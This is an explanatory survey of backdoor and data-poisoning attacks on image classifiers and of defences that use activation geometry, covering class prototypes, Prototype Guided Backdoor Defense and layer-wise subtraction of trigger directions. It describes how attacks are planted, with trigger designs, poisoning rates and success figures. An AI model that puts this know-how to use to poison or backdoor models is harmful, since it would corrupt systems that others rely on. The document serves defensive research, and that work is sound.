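# Detecting backdoor and data-poisoning attacks from the geometry of neural network activations

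## Backdoors, poisoned data and what a defender can observe

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or feature. The network works as its owner expects on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The best-studied way to plant one is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training examples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep networks to 2017.

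One family of detection methods records the numbers that a network computes for each input, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and examines where the points lie and which way a trigger moves them. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that images remain the usual test case, although text has received more attention since 2022.

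### How an attacker plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Suppose an attacker alters 75 of the training images, mostly trucks, frogs and other things that are not birds, by painting a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern into the corner of each and changing its label to "bird". Someone else then trains a network on the collection in the normal way. The network learns to recognise birds, but it also learns to associate the corner pattern with the label "bird", so it classifies a photograph of a ship with that pattern in its corner as a bird.

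Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran this attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough. The altered training images are called poisoned samples, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. "Bird" is the target class, and any input that carries the pattern is a triggered input.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets* and tested it on American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and their network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, a gap too small to make an owner suspicious. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with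 95% confidence.

Attackers can also plant backdoors by changing a model's weights or architecture directly. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on attacks against deployed models, distinguishes these changes from data poisoning. The standard example of a weight attack is in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), where Liu, Ma and colleagues started from trained networks and did not need the original training data. They chose a few internal neurons and tuned the pixels inside a small stamp until those neurons responded strongly. Then they retrained the later layers so that the same neurons led to the target class. A user who downloads such a model has no poisoned training set to inspect.

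### Poison without a trigger, and poison with correct labels

Some poisoning involves no trigger. The attacker may want to lower the model's accuracy generally, or to make it misclassify a few specific, unaltered test inputs. The first kind of attack tends to be easy to notice. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify a target class 99% of the time, and they note that a routine validation test would expose it. Both kinds need their own detection methods, because there is no trigger whose effect a defender could measure.

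The main division among backdoor attacks is whether the attacker relabels the poisoned samples. Attacks that do, like the bird example, are called dirty-label. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample keeps a label that looks right to a human.

Wrong labels make poisoned images easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score how well the labels fitted the images in a training set where 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the worst fit were poisoned, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person looking through those 300 would notice the mislabelled trucks.

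Correct labels remove that clue but make the backdoor harder to plant. A network can already recognise a bird by its beak and wings, so training does little to make it learn the corner pattern. When Turner and colleagues stamped the pattern on a quarter of the target class's images and changed nothing else, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the images slightly before stamping them, which made the usual features unreliable and the pattern the easiest thing to learn. With 75 such images, the attack passed 50% success for half the classes.

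Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, marked images without otherwise distorting them, but had to poison many more of them. With the handwritten digit 4 as the target, marking 20% of the training 4s gave a success rate of 23%, and marking 30% gave 67%. By their account, attacks that also change the labels usually need to poison only 1% to 4%.

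Percentages like these need a stated denominator. If an attacker relabels 500 CIFAR-10 images as birds, the poisoned images make up 1% of the training set but 9% of the images labelled "bird" (500 of 5,500). The second figure, which Guo and colleagues call the class poisoning ratio, matters more for a method that examines one class at a time.

### The attacks whose names recur

Later attacks mostly changed the trigger, either to hide it from people or to break an assumption behind some defence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second picture into the original image. The blend can be faint in the training data, where someone might look, and stronger when the attacker uses the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warped the image instead of adding anything to it. Human inspectors misjudged 28% of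 the images in their test, compared with less than 8% for each of four older attacks.

Other attacks vary the trigger from image to image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* that the main defences of the time worked only because every poisoned image carried the same pattern. Nguyen and Tran (2020) went further in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and trained the network so that a trigger made for one image does not work on another. Two more attacks try to make the trigger nearly invisible in other ways. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) hid it in fine-grained colour variation in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, and Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) reduced the number of colour shades in *BppAttack*.

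| Attack | What the trigger looks like | How the attacker plants it |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small fixed patch or sticker | Relabelled training images |
| TrojanNN | Small stamp or logo shape filled with tuned pixels | Retraining a finished model |
| Blended | Faint overlay of a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty or random noise | Relabelled training images |
| SIG | Faint wave-like stripes, or a gradual change in brightness | Correctly labelled training images |
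| Label-consistent | Small pattern in one or all four corners, on slightly distorted images | Correctly labelled training images |
| WaNet | Slight, smooth warping of the whole image | Relabelled images, with control of training |
| Sample-specific (ISSBA or SSBA) | Invisible noise, different for each image, that encodes a hidden string | Relabelled training images |
| Input-Aware | A pattern that a second network generates for each image | Relabelled images, with control of training |
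| BPP | Fewer colour shades, with dithering to disguise the steps | Control of training |
| FTrojan | Tiny changes at middle and high frequencies of the colour channels, spread over the image | Relabelled training images |

Defence papers test BadNets and Blended more often than any other attacks, by Abad and colleagues' count. Good results against those two are therefore common, but they are little evidence that a defence works against the other attacks in the table.

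### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a simple non-linear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

aₗ = φ(Wₗ aₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

Here a₀ is the input, and aₗ is its activation at layer l. One layer of the digit classifier in BadNets has 512 neurons, so that layer maps each digit image to a point in 512-dimensional space. The last layer outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

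Two quantities describe how such vectors relate. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The product u · v multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The projection of u onto the direction of v measures how far u reaches along v:

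proj(u, v) = (u · v) / ‖v‖

If v = (1, 0), the vector u = (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v and a projection of 3 onto it. Doubling u to (6, 8) raises the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. In backdoor detection, u is often the trigger displacement, the change in an input's activation when the trigger is added, and v is a class direction, which runs from the average activation of one class to that of another. The defender can then use the cosine to check whether the trigger pushes the input toward the target class, and the projection to measure how far.

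### One label, two reasons

The poisoned CIFAR-10 network labels a photograph of a sparrow "bird" because of the sparrow's shape and feathers. It also labels a photograph of a truck "bird" when the pattern is in the corner, and only the pattern can account for that label. The network may compute the label differently in the two cases, and every detection method based on activations tries to exploit such a difference.

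There is direct evidence for it. Turner and colleagues followed the training loss, a measure of how badly the network's answers fit the labels, on 300 poisoned images of cars. With the trigger in place the loss was about as low as for clean images, or lower. For the same images without the trigger it stayed high throughout training. So even with correctly labelled poison, the network was classifying by the trigger and had not learned to recognise those cars as cars. (The attackers had distorted these images on purpose, and a network might well use both cues on easier ones.)

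In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons behaved the same with or without it. They multiplied the weights feeding those three groups by 20 and retrained the end of the network for Swedish signs. Compared with retraining alone, the multiplication lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1% and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. The larger drop on triggered signs suggests that these neurons carried the backdoor.

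The difference may be too small to detect. Many methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinct groups in activation space. This separation is not guaranteed, and how noticeable a trigger is to a person does not reliably predict it. Abad and colleagues describe the WaNet attack as stealthy in the image but not in the activations, and the Adap-Blend attack as the reverse.

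### Three tasks and what each requires

A defender can use the geometry of a network's activations to clean a training set, check inputs as they arrive, or decide whether a finished model is safe to use. The defender has access to different things in each case.

Screening a training set requires the data, its labels and a model whose activations the defender can read. The defender often trains on the suspect data first, records the activation of every sample, removes the suspicious ones and trains again. The target class is unknown, so the defender has to check each class. A clean reference set, a small collection of inputs that the defender trusts to be free of poison, helps, but some methods don't need one. Someone who receives only a trained model from a third party cannot screen the training set, and both WaNet and Input-Aware assume this situation.

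To check inputs while a model is in use, a defender needs access to the model's internals and, usually, a clean reference set that shows what normal activations look like, but not the training data. The defender doesn't need to know the target class beforehand, because if an input carries a trigger and the attack has worked, the predicted class is the target class. The check must be fast, since users are waiting for the model's output.

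Judging a finished model is harder in one respect, because the defender may never have seen a triggered input. That leaves the model's internals and a clean reference set to work with, and any class could be the target. Some backdoors have no single target, so a search for one suspicious class could miss them. In one BadNets experiment, the trigger made the model classify each digit as the next one up.

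A defender may not have a clean reference set. Abad and colleagues call having one a standard assumption in the literature, but they consider access to clean training data unrealistic for people who download public models, and suggest using fresh samples of the same kind of data instead. A defender who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers cannot use activations.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

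Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the model, T adds the trigger, t is the target class and y is the true class of x. The condition y ≠ t leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. It is easy to forget: the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, has no such condition. On ten equally large classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would then score about 10%, simply for recognising birds as birds.

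Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants a poisoned model to match the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned one. A defender who removes samples or repairs a model also wants clean accuracy to stay high, but fewer than half of the defence papers in Abad and colleagues' review report it.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. The items are training samples, live inputs or whole models, depending on the task. Because poisoned items are rare, both rates can look good even when the detector is of little use. If 75 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% flags about 71 poisoned images and about 2,500 clean ones.

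A backdoor can also survive filtering with a high true positive rate. If an attacker plants 500 relabelled images and the defender finds 80% of them, 100 remain, and 75 were enough in Turner and colleagues' experiment. After filtering, the defender therefore still has to retrain the model and measure the attack success rate again. That measurement requires knowing the trigger, which defenders usually don't know outside an experiment.

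## Computing class prototypes and the directions between them

A defender can compute a class direction without any triggered inputs. This requires a network whose activations the defender can read, a labeled set of clean reference inputs, and a choice of layer.

### From clean inputs to a class direction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every input in the clean reference set through the network, with the weights fixed and any training-time randomness switched off.
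2. Record each input's activation a(x) at the chosen layer.
3. Average the activations class by class. The prototype of class c is P_c = (1/n_c) Σ a(x), where the sum runs over the n_c reference inputs of that class.
4. Subtract. The class direction from c to the target class t is V_c = P_t − P_c.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam et al., 2025) calls the direction V_c a prototype activation vector. A ten-class network has 90 such directions if any class could be the target, and a 200-class network has 39,800, but one prototype per class is enough to compute them all. Each layer has its own activation space, so a defender studying several layers has to compute the prototypes and directions separately for each one. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023), for example, computes a centroid for the target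 class at every layer.

The reference set should resemble the training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that methods for repairing backdoored models worked well with clean data from the same distribution and much worse with data from other distributions. Prototypes probably have the same weakness, since the average activation for studio photographs of birds may be far from the average for blurry snapshots. Leaving out misclassified images, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) does, also helps, because a ship misclassified as a truck pulls the ship average toward the trucks.

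### Pooling, cluster centres, scaling and sample size

A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each of its channels. The last stage of PreAct-ResNet18, a common test network, turns a CIFAR-10 image into 512 channels on a four-by-four grid. Flattening keeps all 8,192 numbers in one vector, while average pooling takes the mean of each channel over the 16 positions and leaves 512. If a small patch changes the activations at only one position, pooling divides the change by 16. Flattening preserves the change, but it also makes a class prototype depend on where objects of that class usually appear in the image.

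Vision transformers also require a choice of which vectors to use. These models split an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. Most add a special token that gathers information for the final decision. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed directions from the special token alone and from all tokens joined end to end. For a variant with no special token, they averaged the tokens. The choice mattered most in early layers, where the special token contained little information about the trigger.

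A class may also be too varied for a single mean to describe well. Amula and colleagues split each class into three clusters with the k-means algorithm and use the average of the three cluster centres as the prototype. This differs from the plain mean when the clusters differ in size. If they hold 80, 15 and 5 images, the five images get a third of the weight. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), a preprint of the same paper with a long appendix, reports tests with more clusters. Against one attack, the success rate after repair was 6.76% with three clusters, 12.14% with five and 45.54% with ten. The success rates of the other attacks changed much less. The preprint describes the effect of using many clusters as slight, which does not seem to fit the rise to 45.54%.

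*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* scales its direction to length 1, which makes directions from different models easier to compare but discards how far the trigger moves an input. That distance can help with detection. *CEPA* (2024) searches for changes in activations that push images into each candidate class, and its detection test worked with the length of the average change and with the spread relative to that length. The mean cosine similarity between the changes did not identify the target class for either attack in the comparison.

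Cosines also depend on where the origin is. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so any two activations from such a layer have a cosine of at least 0, and often a high one even when they belong to different classes. Subtracting the overall mean m from every activation before computing the cosines spreads them out. This doesn't change the class direction, because m cancels: (P_t − m) − (P_c − m) = P_t − P_c.

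The number of inputs a stable prototype needs depends on how widely the class is spread. Let s be the typical distance of a class member from its prototype, and D the distance between the two prototypes. With n inputs per class, the cosine between the estimated and the true class direction is roughly

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + 2s² / (nD²))

Averaging n inputs reduces the squared error of each prototype to about s²/n, where s is the typical distance of an input from its class mean. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of that error is at right angles to the true direction between two classes. If s equals D, the distance between the two class means, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.58 with one image per class, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with 50. Amula and colleagues use 5% of the training data, which is 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100, so by this estimate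 their cosines would be above 0.99 and about 0.96. They also varied the amount of clean data and found that their results changed little.

### Three vectors that are easy to confuse

With T(x) again denoting the triggered version of x, the trigger displacement is a(T(x)) − a(x), and the trigger direction is its average over many inputs. A class direction does not involve a trigger. A third vector is the difference between the mean activations of a group of poisoned inputs and a group of unrelated clean ones.

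| Vector | Formula | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Class direction | P_t − P_c | Labelled clean inputs and a candidate target class |
| Trigger direction | Mean of a(T(x)) − a(x) | The same inputs with and without the trigger, or clean inputs and a way to add the trigger |
| Unpaired difference | Mean activation of poisoned inputs − mean activation of clean inputs | Some inputs already known to be poisoned, and some clean ones |

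The trigger direction requires the most information to compute. Karayalçin and colleagues write that it "requires full knowledge of the backdoor trigger", and they use it to study backdoors, not as a defence. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) estimated it from 100 pairs of images in their experiments. They note that a defender could also reconstruct the trigger and add it to clean images, though the direction is then only as good as the reconstruction.

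Averaging the displacements gives the same vector as subtracting the clean mean from the triggered mean, if both means cover the same images. Pairing is useful because the content of the images cancels. For example, every ship in the triggered set is also in the clean set, so the difference contains nothing about ships.

An unpaired difference retains some of the images' content. If the poisoned inputs are mostly trucks and the clean ones mostly ships, the vector mixes the effect of the trigger with the difference between trucks and ships. Ahlers and colleagues combine this vector with a second estimate. To compute it, they blur or compress each poisoned image and subtract the activation of the damaged copy from that of the original. They assume the damage weakens the trigger more than it weakens the real content. Both estimates can be computed without knowing what the trigger looks like,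 but someone must already have found poisoned inputs.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the ship prototype is P_c = (4, 0) and the bird prototype is P_t = (0, 4). The class direction from ships to birds is (−4, 4), which has length 5.66. A ship starts exactly at its prototype, and the trigger moves it to (1.5, 3). The displacement is (−2.5, 3), and its cosine with the class direction is

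((−2.5)(−4) + (3)(4)) / (3.91 × 5.66) = 22 / 22.1 ≈ 0.996

The ship has moved almost exactly toward the bird prototype, but its projection onto the class direction is 3.89, only 69% of the distance between the two prototypes. It is now 1.80 from the bird prototype and 3.91 from the ship prototype, so a classifier that picks the nearest prototype would label it "bird". If all clean birds lie within 1 unit of their prototype, the ship is still outside their cluster.

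Conversely, an unusual ship at (4, 4) might move to (0, 4), the centre of the birds. Its displacement is (−4, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the class direction. A trigger can therefore move an input toward a class without placing it in the class cluster, or place it in the cluster by moving it in a direction other than the class direction.

In this example, the result also depends heavily on which prototype is used for comparison. Someone who inspects training images labelled "bird" would compare the poisoned ones with clean birds. For the first ship, the difference from the bird prototype is (1.5, −1). This difference has a cosine of −0.98 with the class direction, so it points back toward the ships. If the trigger had moved that ship all the way to the bird prototype at (0, 4), the difference would have been zero.

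### Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense

Amula and colleagues use class directions to repair a backdoored model. Their premise is that a trigger pushes inputs toward the target class, and they call this a weaker assumption than that triggered inputs cluster near it. (A method with a similar name, which Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, has a different purpose, to train a clean model on poisoned data.)

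They checked the premise on backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 models whose triggers they knew. For each class, they added the trigger to its images, averaged the resulting activations and computed the true shift from the clean prototype to the poisoned one. They then measured the cosine between that shift and the class direction at each of the last three convolutional layers, and averaged it over the classes. The paper shows the results in a bar chart without giving numbers, but describes the alignment at the last of these layers, where the repair operates, as "very good".

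The repair starts with a guess at the target class, which comes from an existing method called Neural Cleanse. The defender computes the prototypes and class directions from the clean data, then trains the model for 35 more passes over the same data. For a clean image x of class c, the loss is

L = L_o + λ L_s, with L_s = cos(∇L_p, V_c) and L_p = ‖a(x) − P_c‖²

L_o is the ordinary classification loss, and λ, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty L_s. The gradient ∇L_p with respect to the activation is 2(a(x) − P_c), so L_s is the cosine between the class direction and the image's offset from its own prototype. In the two-dimensional example, a clean ship at (3, 1) has the offset (−1, 1), which points straight at the birds, so it receives the highest possible penalty, while a clean ship at (5, −1) receives the lowest. Activations shift during training, so every five passes the method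 recomputes the prototypes and blends them with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of 0.75.

This training uses no triggered images. The paper suggests that discouraging movement toward the target class strengthens the features that support each image's correct label. This is an intuition, and its only support is the results.

The method can also convert the prototypes into the activation space of DINO, a large pre-trained vision model, subtract them there and convert the result back. Both conversions are linear, so the effect is much like multiplying V_c by a matrix that gives some of its components more weight than others. On CIFAR-10, a plain difference of prototypes was enough to remove the backdoors, but it reduced clean accuracy much more. According to the preprint, the repaired models averaged 87.22% clean accuracy with the DINO step and 77.33% without it, down from 92.26%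 before repair. Attack success was 3.02% with the step and 1.54% without it.

### Results by attack

The tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The poisoning rate was 10% for CIFAR-100 and 1% for the others. Amula and colleagues also built three attacks on a celebrity face classifier, with sunglasses, a tattoo or a face mask as the trigger. They describe their defence as the first that works against such triggers.

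| Attack | Data | Clean accuracy before → after | Attack success before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Mean of four datasets | 78.33% → 75.17% | 88.67% → 4.81% |
| Trojan (large patch) | Mean of four datasets | 79.53% → 70.96% | 99.64% → 6.99% |
| Blended | Mean of four datasets | 79.44% → 68.94% | 96.08% → 4.92% |
| WaNet | Mean of three datasets | 83.95% → 82.67% | 90.40% → 1.12% |
| SIG | CIFAR-10 | 92.90% → 87.18% | 89.04% → 0.31% |
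| Input-Aware | CIFAR-10 | 90.49% → 89.43% | 91.01% → 2.68% |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 93.33% → 71.67% | 86.19% → 4.97% |
| Tattoo | Faces | 78.40% → 86.53% | 72.10% → 2.40% |
| Mask | Faces | 69.23% → 63.46% | 99.69% → 3.33% |

(The WaNet row averages the paper's results for the individual datasets. Its own summary row gives 81.77% and 0.90% after repair, which do not match them.)

Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean data is roughly the same method without the penalty. It left attack success at 93.35% for Blended and 99.18% for Trojan, so the penalty seems to account for most of the method's effect on these two attacks. The advantage disappears against WaNet, where FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that favours solutions which stay accurate when the weights change slightly, left attack success at 1.20% and clean accuracy at 86.88%.

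Results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. For BadNets, attack success after repair was below 1% on three datasets but 18.39% on Tiny-ImageNet. The other two attacks on Tiny-ImageNet still had success rates of 21.05% (Trojan) and 14.09% (Blended), and clean accuracy fell from about 57% to between 41% and 49%. Amula and colleagues connect the weaker results with the low poisoning rate, but the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models had the same 1% rate and much better results. The number of classes may matter more. Most of the competing defences did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, and the one that completely removed two of the three backdoors cut clean accuracy to 30% or less.

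The paper reports an average loss of 7% in clean accuracy, but the loss was more than ten percentage points for Blended and more than 21 for sunglasses. The paper's overall score can obscure such losses because it averages the share of attack success removed and the share of clean accuracy kept. The sunglasses model scores 0.86 despite losing nearly a quarter of its accuracy. The face datasets are also small, with 41 to 53 images per class. If the clean reference set was 5% of the data, as the preprint's standard settings specify, each prototype came from two or three images. The preprint also lists different settings for each face attack, which a defender who did not know the trigger could not have chosen.

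The WaNet and Input-Aware models may have too low an accuracy before any defence is applied. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that BackdoorBench, the toolkit Amula and colleagues used to build their attacked models, never reduces the learning rate in its default settings for these two attacks, so training stops before the models reach their full accuracy. Amula and colleagues' results show the same pattern: their WaNet model on CIFAR-10 starts at 89.98%, and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 93.39%. The prototype method leaves it at 88.54%, which is 1.4 points below the starting accuracy but 4.9 points below the fine-tuned accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend also applying each defence to a matching model that was never poisoned, to measure how much the defence itself lowers accuracy, but Amula and colleagues don't report this test.

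### Repair without knowing the target class

If the defender doesn't know the target class, the method can treat each class as the target in turn. On CIFAR-10, it changes the assumed target every three passes. Training takes longer when there are many classes, and CIFAR-100 needs about 100 passes.

This variant also handles attacks with no single target. When the BadNets trigger shifted every class to the next one, the attack success rate fell from 85.06% to 1.04%, slightly lower than the 1.75% that the standard method reached with full knowledge of the targets. The figures for ordinary attacks are less certain, because the summary table gives an average of 1.47% for Trojan after repair, but the preprint's results for the three datasets are 19.54%, 1.3% and 0%, which average 6.9%.

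Another variant replaces the class direction with a trigger direction for each class, computed from a reconstructed trigger. The preprint also tests this variant with the real trigger, which gave very little benefit over the class directions on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five attacks, the real trigger directions left an attack success of 1.63% and a clean accuracy of 86.36%, compared with 3.02% and 87.22% for the class directions, which need no trigger.

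The method also worked against an attack that trains the model to give poisoned and clean samples similar activations. Attack success fell from 98.08% to 0.34% with the BadNets trigger and from 93.15% to 0.40% with WaNet, although the WaNet model lost more than ten points of clean accuracy. This training strategy targets defences that look for separate clusters, and an attacker who knew about the directional penalty might have trained the model differently. Amula's May 2026 thesis, *Towards Robust and Scalable Post Hoc Model Adjustment Techniques in Deep Learning*, extends the method to corrective unlearning, which aims to undo the influence of bad training data, and reports that it outperformed existing unlearning methods.

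### Why a successful repair is weak evidence for detection

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense repairs a model that the defender already believes to be backdoored. It does not decide whether a particular image carries a trigger or whether a training sample is poisoned, so it has no true or false positive rate.

The comparison with real triggers suggests that a class direction computed from clean data can stand in for a trigger direction, at least near the end of an image classifier. But the variant that cycles through every class works nearly as well, even though most of the directions it penalises are unrelated to the backdoor. Amula and colleagues suggest that cycling works because it keeps the prototypes well separated. If so, some of the benefit comes from separating the classes in general, and a good repair doesn't prove that the method found the trigger's direction.

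Detection also requires displacements to be consistent across individual inputs, and averages can hide how much they vary. In the two-dimensional example, the displacements (−1, 7) and (−7, 1) average to (−4, 4), which points exactly along the class direction, yet each has a cosine of only 0.8 with it. The alignment chart compares class averages, so it doesn't show how many individual inputs would pass a given threshold. It also omits clean inputs, which are needed to measure a detector's false positive rate.

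Detection is even harder in use, because the detector receives the triggered ship without the original. It has the activation (1.5, 3) and the model's label, "bird", but it cannot compute the displacement from (4, 0). An unusual but genuine bird could have the same activation. The detector can measure how far the input's activation lies from those of other birds, but this is useful only at a layer where that distance exceeds the normal variation among them.

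## At which layers the shift toward the target class appears

An image of a ship with the trigger may differ most from clean bird images at one layer, while the trigger's effect is easiest to undo at another. A method that subtracts this effect needs a layer where it is similar for every image. Which layers these are depends on the attack. The best evidence comes from experiments that add or remove the trigger direction at one layer and record how the predicted label changes.

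### Interventions and cluster plots

Suppose the activations of clean birds and of trucks with the corner pattern form two separate clouds when reduced to two dimensions. This shows that the activations differ at that layer, but not that later layers use the difference. A network trained on clean data may also respond to a black-and-white square in the corner. Its activations for trucks with and without the square could then form two clouds, even though it would label all of them "truck".

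An intervention tests whether the network uses the difference. The researcher runs an image through the network up to some layer, adds or subtracts a vector there, and then runs the remaining layers. If adding the trigger direction to the activation of a clean truck image produces the label "bird", the direction is sufficient to set off the backdoor. If subtracting it from the activation of a triggered truck image brings back the label "truck", the backdoor depended on it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, suppressing a feature to test whether it is necessary and amplifying it to test whether it is sufficient.

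A related technique, activation patching, replaces all or part of a layer's activation with values from another input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the replaced part can be a whole layer, a single neuron or a subspace. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the evidence is strong when several interventions agree and the effect carries over to new examples. The book adds that a single intervention can mislead if the network has a second, redundant route to the same behaviour, if the behaviour depends on many directions at once, or if the inserted values do not fit the rest of the activation.

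*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* used a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and moved the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along the trigger direction in small steps. The average probability of the target class rose smoothly from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 60% of the full displacement and nearly 100% at the full displacement. This is good evidence that the measured direction affects the label. It is weaker evidence that the direction is specific to the backdoor, because in the late layers of any classifier, moving an activation far enough toward a class will produce that class's label. Comparing the trigger direction with the ordinary class direction, or repeating the test on an unpoisoned network, would help show whether the effect is specific to the backdoor.

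### Subtracting the trigger direction at five depths

Ahlers and colleagues used FIRE, their repair method, to make the most systematic comparison of depths in convolutional networks. They computed the trigger direction from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images after the first convolution and after each of the four blocks of layers that follow. They then subtracted the direction from the activations of triggered images at one of these five points at a time, and measured how many images the network assigned to their true class.

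This is a stricter test than a fall in attack success. Any large disturbance might stop a network from answering "bird", but only a fairly exact correction will make it answer "ship" for ships and "truck" for trucks. If b(x) is the trigger displacement of image x and b̄ is the trigger direction, the repaired activation is

a(T(x)) − b̄ = a(x) + (b(x) − b̄)

The repaired activation is therefore the clean activation plus an error equal to the difference between this image's displacement and the average displacement. Accuracy recovers when the displacements are consistent enough for the remaining layers to tolerate this error.

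The experiment covered seven attacks and three set-ups, all with a poisoning rate of 10%: PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the same network on German traffic signs, and the deeper PreAct-ResNet34 on CIFAR-10. One of the attacks, Blind, tampers with the calculation of the training loss. These are the results for the first set-up:

| Attack | No repair | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Clean accuracy |
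|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.27% | 91.12% | **91.66%** | 91.63% | 91.33% | 78.64% | 91.84% |
| Blended | 0.18% | **92.97%** | 90.18% | 78.83% | 67.64% | 50.55% | 93.57% |
| FTrojan | 0.00% | **93.52%** | 92.63% | 75.64% | 55.13% | 38.91% | 93.56% |
| Blind | 0.40% | 74.30% | 76.02% | **76.48%** | 69.02% | 4.27% | 80.17% |
| BPP | 0.39% | 0.72% | 82.71% | **85.70%** | 84.34% | 66.62% | 90.99% |
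| WaNet | 3.90% | 13.33% | 7.30% | **89.69%** | 87.42% | 59.96% | 91.19% |
| Input-Aware | 2.54% | 2.66% | 4.24% | 8.84% | 22.36% | **88.13%** | 91.28% |

(All columns except the last give the share of triggered images that the network assigned to their true class. Bold marks the best depth.)

The best depth depends mainly on the attack. For five of the seven attacks, it was the same in all three set-ups. For BadNets and Blind, it moved by only one block, and results at the two blocks differed by at most about two percentage points. Performance at other depths varied more across set-ups. After the second block, subtraction recovered 91.48% of FTrojan images in the deeper network but only 47.32% on traffic signs.

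At the best depth, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 cases, according to the paper's table, although the paper describes this as "over half". The two largest gaps were on traffic signs, where accuracy on triggered images was 84.10% for Input-Aware, against 97.51% on clean images, and 84.96% for BPP, against 96.79%. The Blind attack's model did not train properly on the same data and reached a clean accuracy of only 57.28%, so its results mean little. Ahlers and colleagues used the default settings of the BackdoorBench toolkit. Xu and colleagues found that the toolkit's WaNet and Input-Aware models were under-trained, so more training might change the results for those two attacks.

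### Why fixed triggers come out at the first layer

The good results after the first convolution can be explained without any movement toward the target class. In a standard PreAct-ResNet, the first convolution comes before any non-linear function, so it is a linear operation on the pixels. Subtracting the trigger direction just after it therefore has the same effect as editing the picture.

Blended mixes an overlay τ into each image x with some weight w, so that T(x) = (1 − w)x + wτ. If m is the average of the clean images, the average change is w(τ − m), and subtracting it gives

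(1 − w)x + wτ − w(τ − m) = (1 − w)x + wm

The overlay cancels exactly and leaves the original image, slightly mixed with the average image. For BadNets, the same calculation replaces the patch with the corner of the average image. The network then correctly classifies a nearly clean image.

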